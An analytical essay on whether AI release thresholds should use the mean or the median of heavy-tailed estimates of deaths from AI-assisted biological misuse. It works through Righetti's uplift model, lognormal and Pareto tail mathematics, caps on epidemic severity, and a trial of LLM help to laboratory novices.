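# Mean or Median: Summarising Heavy-Tailed Harm Estimates in AI Release Thresholds

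## What is being estimated, and what is it compared with?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. The test scores don't measure how many people might die, so some researchers have begun to convert them into harm estimates. A harm estimate is a probability distribution over the harm that a release would cause, usually measured in deaths per year. A company or a regulator can then compare the estimate with a limit.

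The comparison requires summarising the distribution as one number, usually the mean or the median. The mean, or expected harm, is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the true quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall below. For biological misuse, the plausible values span several orders of magnitude, and the mean and median differ greatly.

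Suppose a developer's new model would give amateurs some real help with a biological attack. The company has promised not to release any model whose harm is above 25,000 deaths a year. Its analysts' median estimate is 14,000, which is below the limit, so the release would go ahead if the company used the median. The mean of the same distribution is about 57,000, more than twice the limit. Everyone in the company accepts the distribution and the chance it implies that the true figure is above the limit, which is a little over one in three. They disagree only about whether to compare the median or the mean with the limit.

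The developer and its limit are invented, but the distribution is closely based on a real estimate. Righetti (2025) estimated 14,000 deaths a year for one scenario of AI assistance, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI. The worked distribution is a lognormal with the same median and, because its log standard deviation is 1.68, the same relative width. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity, here annual deaths, follows a bell curve.

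### From a test score to deaths per year

Righetti's scenario starts from a hypothetical trial in which science graduates attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. Without the AI system 1% of them succeed, and with it 11%. Those ten percentage points are the uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task because they have the AI system. (The scenario also supposes that the system helps with planning, though Righetti leaves the planning factor in the model unchanged.)

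The estimate gets from the trial to a death toll by multiplying six factors. The first three are the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share of them who could do the laboratory work, and the share of those who would get past practical obstacles such as the police. Their product is the number of capable people, which rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The fourth factor is the share who would try in a given year, which Righetti puts at 0.06 per million for science graduates with AI help. The fifth is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, about 20%, and the sixth is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million.

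In Righetti's estimate, an elevenfold increase in the number of people capable of causing an epidemic raises the yearly chance of one sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rises less than the number of people because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers much less inclined to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also starts from a baseline without AI and estimates the increase in expected harm, in this case from cyberattacks.

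The evidence for the six factors is very uneven. Census-like data support the estimate of the number of people, and the history of natural pandemics supports the estimate of severity. The estimate of the share who would try rests on little beyond judgement, and survey answers for science graduates ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti therefore ran 100,000 simulations of the model, drawing new values for the factors each time, and reported the spread of the results in percentiles. The 5th percentile, the value with 5% of the probability below it, was 1,200 deaths a year, and the 95th was 305,000. Together they bound a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the analyst's assumptions are right.

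Such a wide interval usually comes with a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are rare but large enough to contribute much of the mean. Suppose five annual tolls are equally probable: 1,000, 4,000, 14,000, 50,000 and 300,000. The median is 14,000 and the mean is 73,800. If the largest toll becomes 3 million, the mean rises to 613,800 while the median stays the same. Epidemics show a similar pattern. Most of the sources Righetti compared put the average size of an epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when Righetti excluded events that kill more than 100 million people.

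Even a single table can mix means and medians. Multiplying Righetti's central figures gives 1.05% of 2.5 million, or about 26,000 deaths a year, but the published figure is 14,000. This is probably because 2.5 million is close to a mean. Righetti's severity range is 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and a lognormal curve over that range has a mean near 2.7 million and a median of 1 million.

### Chance, and uncertainty about the rate

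Righetti describes the 14,000 figure as expected deaths, which sounds like a mean, but it is the median of the simulations. Both descriptions are correct because the estimate has two layers of uncertainty.

Chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, is uncertainty about what will happen in a given year even if every rate is known. Uncertainty about the rate, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the true probabilities and severities. A single toss of a fair coin, the example in *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), involves only chance variation, which no amount of study can remove. If the coin is bent, the probability of heads is also uncertain, but a few hundred tosses would remove most of that uncertainty.

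Chance variation makes a plain median useless for rare disasters. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the median number of deaths is zero, because 99 times in 100 there is no attack. The median is zero whether the attack would kill ten thousand people or a billion, so a release with that risk would pass any limit on median deaths.

To get a usable median, analysts first have to average over chance. For each possible set of rates, they calculate the expected number of deaths per year, meaning the average those rates would produce. They then take the median of these expected values across the sets.

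In a small example of the two steps, an attack would kill one million people, and analysts give an 80% probability to an attack rate of 0.1% a year and a 20% probability to a rate of 5% a year. The two middle columns show the probability of each combination.

| Possible rate | Attack (1,000,000 deaths) | No attack (0 deaths) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year (80% probable) | 0.08% | 79.92% | 1,000 |
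| 5% a year (20% probable) | 1.00% | 19.00% | 50,000 |
| Both rates together | 1.08% | 98.92% | 10,800 |

The median over the four combinations is zero, because almost 99% of the probability lies on years without an attack. The median over the two rates is 1,000 deaths a year, because the lower rate has more than half the probability. The mean is 10,800 whether it is calculated as 1.08% of a million or as the weighted average of 1,000 and 50,000. An analyst who reports a median therefore needs to say whether it covers the combinations or the rates, which is unnecessary for a mean. With a limit of 5,000 deaths a year, this release would pass on the median over rates but fail on the mean. Of the 10,800 deaths in that mean, 10,000 come from the higher rate, which the analysts think is probably wrong.

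If the analysts learned the true rate, the last column would contain a single figure, and the mean and median over rates would be equal. Whether an attack happened in a particular year would still depend on chance. The two statistics can differ only when the analysts do not know the rates.

Righetti's simulations work like the table, but with 100,000 rows instead of two and less clearly separated layers. The severity range runs from roughly the toll of Ebola to somewhat below that of COVID-19. These are the sizes of single outbreaks, not averages over many, so the spread probably includes some chance variation.

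Some statisticians object to the second step. The mathematics is the same for both layers, as *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) points out, but only the use of probability for imperfect knowledge is controversial. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) reports the view that probability applies only to chance variation, but sides with the majority, who interpret a probability for a rate as a degree of belief or accept it as a practical convenience. Anyone who rejects such probabilities has no distribution over rates, and so no mean or median to compare with a limit. This is a serious objection to numerical harm estimates, but it gives no reason to prefer one statistic to the other.

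### What a threshold has to name

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, used as a stand-in for risk, such as Righetti's ten-point gain in the laboratory trial.

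Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they find risk estimates too unreliable to decide a release alone. They advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to work out where to set capability thresholds. Developers do rely mostly on capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that AI risk estimates remain more qualitative than those in established fields. The choice between mean and median still matters when a company derives a capability threshold from a risk threshold. If it asks which test score corresponds to 25,000 deaths a year, it will get a lower, and so stricter, score with the mean than with the median.

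Whichever way a company uses it, a risk threshold is incomplete until it names the quantity, the period, the baseline and the statistic.

The quantity being estimated is defined by both the type of harm and the scenarios that count. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths covers only epidemics started by lone individuals or groups of up to five people, and leaves out states, larger organisations and other weapons. Comparing it with a limit meant for all biological misuse would make a model look safer than it is. Koessler and colleagues argue that a narrower scope calls for a lower limit. US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and the regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. The definition also needs to state the territory, which for AI may have to be the whole world because companies sell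 their services everywhere and an attack can happen anywhere.

A twelve-month period fits the business year, but a weapon may take several years to develop, and the harm would then fall outside the period. As the period gets longer, the mean grows steadily, but a plain median can jump. If the chance of an attack is 1% each year, independent of other years, the median number of deaths is zero for any period up to 68 years and rises to the full toll of an attack at 69.

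The baseline is the situation the analyst compares the release with. Marginal risk is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. Koessler and colleagues want it stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In Righetti's scenario, 2,000 of the 14,000 deaths would occur anyway, so the marginal figure is 12,000. That is the difference between two medians, which need not equal the median of the difference, whereas the difference between two means always equals the mean of the difference. A lognormal curve with the median and relative width of Righetti's baseline has a mean near 8,000, so by means the release adds about 49,000 deaths a year. The hypothetical developer's limit of 25,000 still lies between the two marginal figures, so the release passes by medians and fails by means.

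"Without the release" can mean several things. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a fixed historical baseline with one that moves as other models come out. A fixed baseline can penalise a careful company when its rivals are careless. A moving baseline permits what the forum calls "risk creep". For example, five releases that each add 20,000 deaths a year would all pass a marginal limit of 25,000, but together they would add 100,000. Developers still used different baselines in 2025. Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, did not already make possible.

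The remaining item is the statistic, which is easy to omit because a limit can look precise without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks companies to express the greatest risk they will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold may consist of one such pair, for instance an expected value, or of several. An expected value multiplies likelihood by severity, so a 1% chance of a million deaths counts the same as 10,000 certain deaths. But the term "expected deaths" does not specify which statistic to use when the 1% is itself uncertain. Righetti uses it for a median over uncertain rates, and another analyst could use it for the mean.

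In full, the invented developer's promise might be that the mean estimate of additional deaths per year worldwide from biological attacks must stay below 25,000. The deaths are additional to those in a world where the company does not release the model, and the mean is taken over the analysts' uncertainty about the rates. The distribution in the worked example fails this test, but would pass if the company replaced "mean" with "median".

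## Why do the mean and the median differ so much?

A harm estimate for biological misuse is a product of uncertain factors. Multiplying them pushes the mean above the median because errors by the same ratio in opposite directions don't cancel. If the central guess for a factor is 10, a true value ten times larger is 90 above the guess, while a true value ten times smaller is only 9 below it.

Suppose a factor is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 times its central value. In units of that value, its median is 1 and its mean is 3.7. An analyst then multiplies it by a second, independent factor with the same distribution. Of the nine equally likely products, one is 0.01, two are 0.1, three are 1, two are 10 and one is 100. The median is still 1, but the mean is 13.7 (3.7 × 3.7), and 81% of that mean comes from the one product where both factors are high. A third such factor would raise the mean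 to about 51 and leave the median at 1.

### How factors combine into a lognormal

The natural logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. When the factors are independent, their log variances add too, a variance being the square of a standard deviation. Factors with log standard deviations s₁, s₂ and s₃ therefore give a product whose log standard deviation s satisfies

s² = s₁² + s₂² + s₃².

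According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities approaches a bell curve as long as no single quantity dominates. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so under the same conditions it roughly follows a bell curve. The product is therefore roughly lognormal, even if none of the factors is.

The product spreads more widely when its factors tend to rise and fall together. With two factors, a correlation of ρ between their logarithms adds 2ρs₁s₂ to the log variance. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed expected a positive correlation, because people who are more likely to succeed at making a weapon may also be more likely to try. If two lognormal factors each have a log standard deviation of 1, the mean of their product is 2.7 times its median when they are independent and 4.5 times when ρ is 0.5.

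### Finding the mean and the tail share

A lognormal quantity has the form exp(μ + sZ), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm, and Z follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z is equally likely to fall above or below 0, so the median is exp(μ).

To find the mean, multiply each value exp(μ + sz) by its probability density, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and add up the results over all z. The exponents combine neatly:

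sz − z²/2 = s²/2 − (z − s)²/2.

The first term on the right is a constant, and the second gives the original bell curve shifted right by s units. The mean is therefore exp(μ + s²/2), and the ratio of the mean to the median is exp(s²/2). In the worked distribution s is 1.68, so s²/2 is 1.41 and the ratio is 4.1. Multiplying the median of 14,000 deaths a year by 4.1 gives the mean of about 57,000.

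The shifted bell curve also shows how much different outcomes contribute to the mean. Its centre is at z = s, so half of the mean comes from outcomes more than s standard deviations above the median on the log scale. In the worked distribution, these are outcomes above 235,000 deaths a year, which have a combined probability of less than 5%. Outcomes below the median have a combined probability of 50% but contribute less than 5% of the mean.

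The tail share is the fraction of the mean contributed by outcomes above a stated percentile. If that percentile lies z standard deviations above the median on the log scale, the tail share is Φ(s − z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the top 5% of cases z is 1.645, and for the top 1% it is 2.326. The logarithm of the mean is s²/2 above μ, which is s/2 standard deviations, so the mean is at percentile Φ(s/2).

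| Log standard deviation s | Top of 90% interval divided by bottom | Mean divided by median | Percentile of the mean | Share of mean from top 5% of cases | Share of mean from top 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.6 | 69th | 26% | 9% |
| 1.68 | 250 | 4.1 | 80th | 51% | 26% |
| 3 | 19,000 | 90 | 93rd | 91% | 75% |

The ratio of the mean to the median grows quickly with s because it depends on s squared. At s = 1, the choice between them matters only if the estimate is already close to the limit. At s = 3, the analysts think there is a 93% chance that the true value is below the mean, and nearly all of the mean comes from the highest 5% of possible values.

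### Getting s from a published interval

Published estimates rarely give s, but many give a 90% interval. On the log scale, that interval runs from 1.645 standard deviations below the median to 1.645 above it, a distance of 3.29. The formula is therefore

s = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29.

The upper end of Righetti's interval of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths is 254 times the lower end. The natural logarithm of 254 is 5.54, and dividing that by 3.29 gives 1.68.

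The ratio of the mean to the median depends on which interval the analysts meant. The divisor is 3.92 for a 95% interval and 2.56 for an 80% interval, so the range from 1,200 to 305,000 would imply a mean 2.7 times the median if it were a 95% interval and ten times the median if it were an 80% interval. Overconfident analysts, whose "90%" intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time, would understate the ratio by more than half.

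The formula also assumes that the median is in the middle of the interval on the log scale. The middle of Righetti's interval is about 19,000, somewhat above the published median of 14,000, so the simulated values extend further above the median than below it. The worked distribution is centred on the published median, so its 90% interval is about 880 to 222,000. A lognormal with the published 90% interval would have a mean of about 79,000, so the 57,000 in the running example is a fairly low reconstruction of the mean.

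For the invented developer, the mean exceeds the limit once s is above 1.08, which is when the top of the 90% interval is more than about 35 times the bottom. The mean and the median would lead to the same decision only if the developer knew every factor much better than anyone does now.

Righetti's intermediate results show the uncertainty building up. The table treats each quantity as lognormal and converts its published 90% interval into a log variance and a ratio.

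| Quantity, with AI help | Published 90% interval | Log variance s² | Implied mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People capable of making a virus | 206,000 to 4.87 million | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% to 12.75% | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| Deaths per year | 1,200 to 305,000 | 2.83 | 4.1 |

Together, the share who would try and the chance that an attack spreads add 0.90 to the log variance. Severity adds about 1.0, which is less than its stated range would suggest. If 100,000 to 10 million deaths were the 90% interval of an independent lognormal, severity would add 1.96 and the final ratio of mean to median would be 6.6. The simulations probably drew severities from a narrower distribution.

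Six experts and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's model and showed a similar pattern. Their typical 90% interval spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths. Lognormal distributions with 90% intervals of those widths have means 1.3, 2.7 and 9 times their medians.

### When the mean depends on a cap

The lognormal is only an approximation, and the central limit theorem is least reliable in the tail, which contributes much of the mean. The approximation can be badly wrong if one factor has a much heavier tail than the others. Severity may be such a factor, because the sizes of natural epidemics seem to follow a Pareto distribution.

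In a Pareto distribution with minimum value m, the probability of exceeding x is (m/x)^α for any x above m. The exponent α controls how quickly large values become rare. The median is m × 2^(1/α). The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less.

The median and mean are close at α = 2, where they are 1.4m and 2m. At α = 1.1, the median is only 1.9m, but the mean is 11m. The top fraction p of cases accounts for p^(1 − 1/α) of the mean, so the top 5% account for 22% of it at α = 2 and 76% at α = 1.1.

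Dividing the possible death tolls into tenfold bands, such as 1 to 10 million and 10 to 100 million, shows why the mean is infinite. At α = 1, each band is a tenth as probable as the one below it but has tolls ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. If the bands go on forever, the total has no limit. At α = 0.71, each band adds almost twice as much as the one below it, so the largest and least probable events dominate the mean.

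No epidemic can kill more people than there are, so the expected death toll is finite in practice. But a cap replaces an infinite mean with one that depends on the cap. If values above a cap C count as equal to C, and α is below 1, the mean is

[m(C/m)^(1 − α) − αm] / (1 − α).

Righetti defines an epidemic as at least 10,000 deaths. With that minimum and an exponent of 0.71, the median is about 27,000 deaths. The mean is about 470,000 if deaths are capped at 100 million, and about 1.75 million if they are capped at 8 billion, roughly the world's population. The choice of cap changes the mean almost fourfold and leaves the median unchanged, even though the probability of exceeding 100 million deaths is only 0.14% in this example.

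The mean also depends on how the analyst applies the cap. Discarding events above 100 million, instead of counting each as 100 million, would lower the mean from 470,000 to about 330,000.

A cap matters much less for a moderately wide lognormal. Counting every value above 1 million deaths a year as 1 million would lower the mean of the worked distribution from 57,000 to 52,000, and a cap of 10 million would hardly change the mean. At s = 3, the lognormal starts to resemble the Pareto case. With the same median of 14,000, half of its mean would come from outcomes above 113 million deaths a year.

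Assuming a lognormal for the whole harm estimate can hide an infinite mean in one factor. When an uncapped Pareto severity multiplies independent factors with thinner tails, the product has the same tail exponent as the severity. If that exponent is below 1, the severity and the product both have infinite means, however precisely the analysts know the other factors.

### The severity of real pandemics

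The exponent of 0.71 comes from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), which compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. The records gave both the duration and the number of deaths for 182 of them. Intensity is the number of deaths per thousand people in the world per year of an epidemic's duration. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7, based on an estimate of 32 million deaths.

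The intensities fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which behaves like an ordinary Pareto at high values but bends at low ones. Among epidemics above a threshold i₀, the probability of exceeding intensity i is

[1 + ξ(i − i₀)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Marani and colleagues set i₀ at 0.001, equivalent to about 8,000 deaths a year today, and estimated a scale σ of 0.0113 and a shape ξ of 1.40. For intense epidemics, the curve approaches a Pareto distribution with exponent 1/1.40, or about 0.71. Because this exponent is below 1, the mean is infinite without a cap.

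The curve fits the data well over almost four orders of magnitude. Because historical death tolls are unreliable, the researchers also refitted it 10,000 times, randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50% in either direction, and the result changed little. A more serious limitation is that they excluded epidemics ended by vaccines or effective treatments, as well as all epidemics after 1945. The curve therefore describes the severity of epidemics without modern medicine, and severe epidemics may now be rarer relative to mild ones.

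Marani and colleagues originally estimated that an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza would now occur once in 400 years on average. The *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) revised this to once in 879 years, so the original estimate of the frequency was roughly double the corrected one. Because the exponent is 0.71 in both versions, the error did not affect whether the mean severity depends on a cap.

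Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, needed a mean to compare the expected losses from pandemics with the cost of vaccine factories. They used the same curve, with a shape of 1.41, and the frequency of epidemics in the last 20 years of the data. They then had to decide how far to extend the curve beyond the historical record. One natural limit is 1,000 deaths per thousand people, which is human extinction, but they doubted that the Pareto pattern would hold anywhere near it.

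Glennerster and colleagues set their baseline cap at 17.8 deaths per thousand per year, the intensity of the 1918 influenza if it killed 100 million people over three years. This is about three times the intensity that Marani and colleagues recorded for the same event, so even a cap taken from history involves judgement. Glennerster and colleagues recalculated the expected losses with the cap halved, doubled and removed, and reported them in dollars, valuing a life at $1.3 million and allowing for economic growth and discounting. Reversing those steps gives the approximate number of expected deaths.

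| Cap on intensity | Expected mortality losses per year | Implied expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | $339 billion | 160,000 |
| Baseline (17.8 per thousand) | $519 billion | 240,000 |
| Twice the baseline | $640 billion | 300,000 |
| None below human extinction | $1,283 billion | 590,000 |

The mean is almost four times as large in the last row as in the first, although all four rows are based on fitting the same curve to the same epidemics. Glennerster and colleagues note that moving a very high cap would hardly matter for a normal distribution, whose tail is thin. They call their baseline conservative, meaning that it avoids overstating the losses. For a release threshold, however, a low cap is less cautious because it makes a model look safer.

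Unlike the mean, the median in this model is the same under every cap. The chance of an epidemic above the threshold is about 13% a year, so the median number of deaths in a year is zero. Among epidemics above the threshold, the median intensity is equivalent to roughly 110,000 deaths a year at today's population. The mean intensity with the baseline cap is equivalent to about 1.8 million, or 16 times the median.

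Both papers are among the sources for Righetti's averages, which fell from 1–4.5 million deaths per epidemic to 0.4–1.1 million without events above 100 million deaths. (Righetti set aside one study of influenza pandemics, which implied about 20 million.) If the two upper figures come from the same source, events of at least 100 million deaths account for 3.4 million of its average, so their probability is at most about 3.4% per epidemic. Removing those events would shift the median only to the old 48th percentile.

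Nobody knows whether engineered epidemics would have the same tail as natural ones. A terrorist might choose a severe virus, or might have to settle for one that is easy to make. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the historical curve implies. Righetti suggests that such a virus may be far harder to design. If the forecasters are right, a fairly low cap is reasonable for this kind of attack, but that depends on a judgement about biology that the historical data cannot confirm.

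Taking the median across rates doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the expected deaths for each set of rates depend on the mean severity. Suppose analysts agree on the distribution of severity and are unsure only about the yearly chance of an epidemic, for which their median is 1.05%. If the mean severity is 1.1 million deaths, their median estimate is about 12,000 deaths a year and the invented developer can release the model, but if the mean is 4.5 million, the estimate rises to about 47,000 and the developer can't. Righetti's simulations appear to draw a single severity in each run instead of using the mean, which makes their median less sensitive to the largest epidemics.

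## What do published estimates of biological misuse report?

Few researchers have tried to turn tests of AI models into estimates of harm, and those who have don't all report the same statistic. Righetti's study is the easiest to check because it gives a central value and a 90% interval for almost every step.

### The figures behind 14,000 deaths a year

Righetti sorts potential attackers into three groups by education and gives each group its own values for the first four of the model's six factors. In the table, an arrow marks a value that changes once an AI system crosses two thresholds, one for help in the laboratory and one for help with planning. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

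| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Implied share of all capable attempts | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

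(The study's own tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped. Elsewhere Righetti treats it as a success rate, and only that reading comes near the published totals.)

Adding up the three groups gives 0.008 capable attempts a year without AI help and 0.057 with it. One attempt in five grows into an epidemic, so AI help raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.16% to 1.1%, close to the published medians of 0.15% and 1.05%. It also shifts the main source of danger from a small number of trained biologists to science graduates, a far larger group whose motives are much less well known.

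The trial in Righetti's scenario would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11%. The others are judgements. Righetti doubles the biologists' success rate because a system that can coach graduates should also be of some use to experts. Righetti also doubles the share of graduates who would try, because people may be more willing to attempt an attack if they know an AI system can help them. If the shares who would try stayed the same in every group, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to only 0.7%, so almost half of the increase depends on the assumption that more people would try.

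Righetti assumes that the share who would get past practical obstacles stays the same, expecting two effects to cancel. Better planning raises the share, but the newly capable people are on average less able than the few who could have succeeded without help.

### Medians called expected deaths

The study's headline figures are medians. According to the caption of its summary chart, the three marks on the author's estimate are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Righetti also puts the median without AI help at about 2,000 deaths when discussing a later chart, and the summary gives that same number as "expected deaths".

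Like the 14,000, the other headline figures are well below the product of their factors. Without AI help, a 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 3,750 deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000. The gap is larger in a more dangerous scenario, where AI also helps to discover new viruses. The central figures for that scenario, a 1.3% chance and 10 million deaths, multiply to 130,000 deaths a year, but the published figure is 52,000.

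Righetti's instructions to the study's reviewers included a warning that most of the expected damage might come from the tail, and an example of how much the mean could depend on the choice of curve. For a hypothetical epidemic, a lognormal with a range of 100,000 to 1 million deaths had a mean of 0.4 million. Extending the range to 10 million raised the mean to 2.7 million, and truncating the wider curve at 10 million lowered it to 1.7 million. The study's headline figures omit the mean, which avoids this sensitivity.

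GovAI's web page for the study gives different numbers from the full report. In the web page's abstract, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, causing about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in harm. In the full report, the chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional deaths, or about $100 billion in harm. The difference could easily cause confusion because other research cites the web page, including *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

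GovAI hasn't dated the web page or marked either version as superseded, but the full report is probably the later one. It cites work from October 2025, thanks two peer reviewers, and supports its figures with tables. The web page's percentages, which rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, match the reviewers' middle answers in the full report, so the web abstract may mix two sets of results or come from an earlier draft. The full report's numbers are better to use because a reader can trace them. The choice of version matters less than the choice of statistic. If the web page's 10,000 deaths came from a distribution as wide as the one in the full report, the corresponding mean would be about 41,000.

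### From medians to means

The last two columns of the next table approximate mean annual deaths from the published percentiles, because Righetti does not publish those means. The first of these columns uses the same lognormal fit as the worked distribution. The second multiplies the mean chance of an epidemic by the mean number of deaths in one.

| Scenario | Published median, deaths per year | Published 90% interval | Mean from lognormal fit | Mean chance × mean severity |
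|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 | 8,000 | 8,600 |
| Help with laboratory work and planning | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 | 57,000 | 65,000 |
| The same, plus virus discovery | 52,000 | 4,000 to 985,000 | 210,000 | 325,000 |

The second method works because the mean of a product equals the product of the means when the factors are independent. With help in the laboratory and with planning, the mean chance of an epidemic is about 2.5 times the median, or 2.6% a year. Multiplying this by 2.5 million deaths, which Righetti describes as a mean over the range, gives 65,000 deaths a year. The two methods aren't fully independent, since both assume a lognormal distribution at some point, but the second doesn't use the interval for deaths. Their results agree closely in the first two rows and less well in the third, where the severity range spans three orders of magnitude.

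Crossing the first two thresholds adds about 57,000 deaths a year by the second method, 49,000 by the lognormal fit and 12,000 by the published medians.

Righetti converts deaths into dollars at $8.75 million per life, a value based on US government guidance, and compares the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At that rate, 12,000 deaths a year cost about $100 billion, and 49,000 deaths cost about $430 billion. The published figure for the scenario that adds virus discovery is $440 billion. Changing the statistic raises the first scenario's estimated cost by about as much as adding virus discovery does.

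The dollar figures also depend on the value assigned to a life, which is an ethical choice. Righetti lists alternatives as low as $1.3 million, the value that Glennerster and colleagues used for pandemics. At that value, the 49,000 additional deaths would cost $64 billion, less than the published figure based on the median. A limit expressed in deaths would not require assigning a dollar value to a life.

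Righetti's appendix on terrorists' motives allows a direct test of the fitted means, because it gives both the mean and the percentiles for three quantities. The published means are 430,000 US adults whose beliefs might justify causing an epidemic, 41,000 who hold an extremist version of those beliefs, and 0.46 attempts per year. Fitting a lognormal to each published median and interval gives 420,000, 41,000 and 0.45. The method works very well here, but these quantities don't include the severity of an epidemic, whose tail is the hardest part to describe.

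For deaths, the main weakness of the fit is that about half of the mean comes from outcomes above the 95th percentile, where Righetti publishes no numbers. Whatever the shape of the curve, the percentiles set a minimum for the mean but no maximum. With AI help, 5% of the probability lies above 305,000 deaths, 45% between 14,000 and 305,000, and another 45% between 1,200 and 14,000. The mean would be at its minimum, about 22,000, if every outcome were at the bottom of its band.

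The minimum is just below the invented developer's limit of 25,000 deaths, so the percentiles alone don't prove that the release would fail on the mean. But the distribution that gives this minimum is very unnatural, with nothing between 14,001 and 304,999. A smooth curve gives a much higher mean. The fitted lognormal's mean would be about 42,000 even if every outcome above 305,000 were counted as exactly 305,000.

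The simulated distribution probably isn't exactly lognormal even below the 95th percentile. Righetti used lognormals for most quantities but beta distributions for percentages. A beta distribution can't go above 100%, which makes the upper tail slightly thinner. However, the published median is off-centre in the interval, and centring the curve on the interval instead raises the mean to about 79,000. The report's conclusion also gives a different interval, 1,000 to 250,000 deaths, but its relative width is almost the same, so the estimated mean hardly changes.

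If the model is right, the mean is plausibly between 40,000 and 90,000 deaths a year, with 57,000 towards the low end. This range is precise enough for the running example, because all of it is above the limit and the median is below the limit.

### Where the tail comes from

Help in the laboratory is the part of the estimate that an experiment can measure, and it contributes little to the gap between mean and median. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Hong and colleagues compared people who had large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind chatbots, with people who did not. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and attempted five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. It was the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier studies of practical laboratory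 work had at most ten participants or covered only a short period.

The estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with an LLM as without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no benefit or even a lower success rate. The top of the interval is 3.5 times the bottom, compared with 254 times for Righetti's estimate of annual deaths. A lognormal fitted to the trial's interval has a mean less than 8% above its median, whether the interval covers 90% or 95% of the probability, so the choice between them would rarely matter for a threshold that referred to this measured uplift.

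This is less reassuring for a person who has to complete all five tasks. If the same unknown ratio applied to each task, the error would compound instead of cancelling out. The log standard deviation would be five times as large, and the mean of the combined ratio would be more than three and a half times its median. The true gap between mean and median would be smaller, because success can't exceed 100% and the benefit may vary between tasks. A trial that measures how many people finish the entire procedure, as in Righetti's scenario, doesn't need this extrapolation, but its result will be imprecise if few novices finish.

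Righetti's scenario assumes that success at the whole procedure rises elevenfold, which is much more help than the trial found. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so later models could help more than it found. Laboratory success is only part of the estimate. The number of capable people accounts for only about a third of the log variance in annual deaths. Severity contributes about 1.0 to that variance, the share who would try about 0.7, and the chance that an attack spreads only 0.2.

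If research eliminated uncertainty about the number of capable people, including their success in the laboratory, and the median stayed at 14,000, the mean would still be 2.6 times the median, or about 36,000 deaths a year. If research eliminated the uncertainty about intent and severity instead, the mean would be 1.7 times the median, or about 24,000. The invented developer's release would fail on the mean in the first case and narrowly pass in the second. Better laboratory trials can shift the centre of the estimate, but they can't settle a disagreement between the mean and the median on their own.

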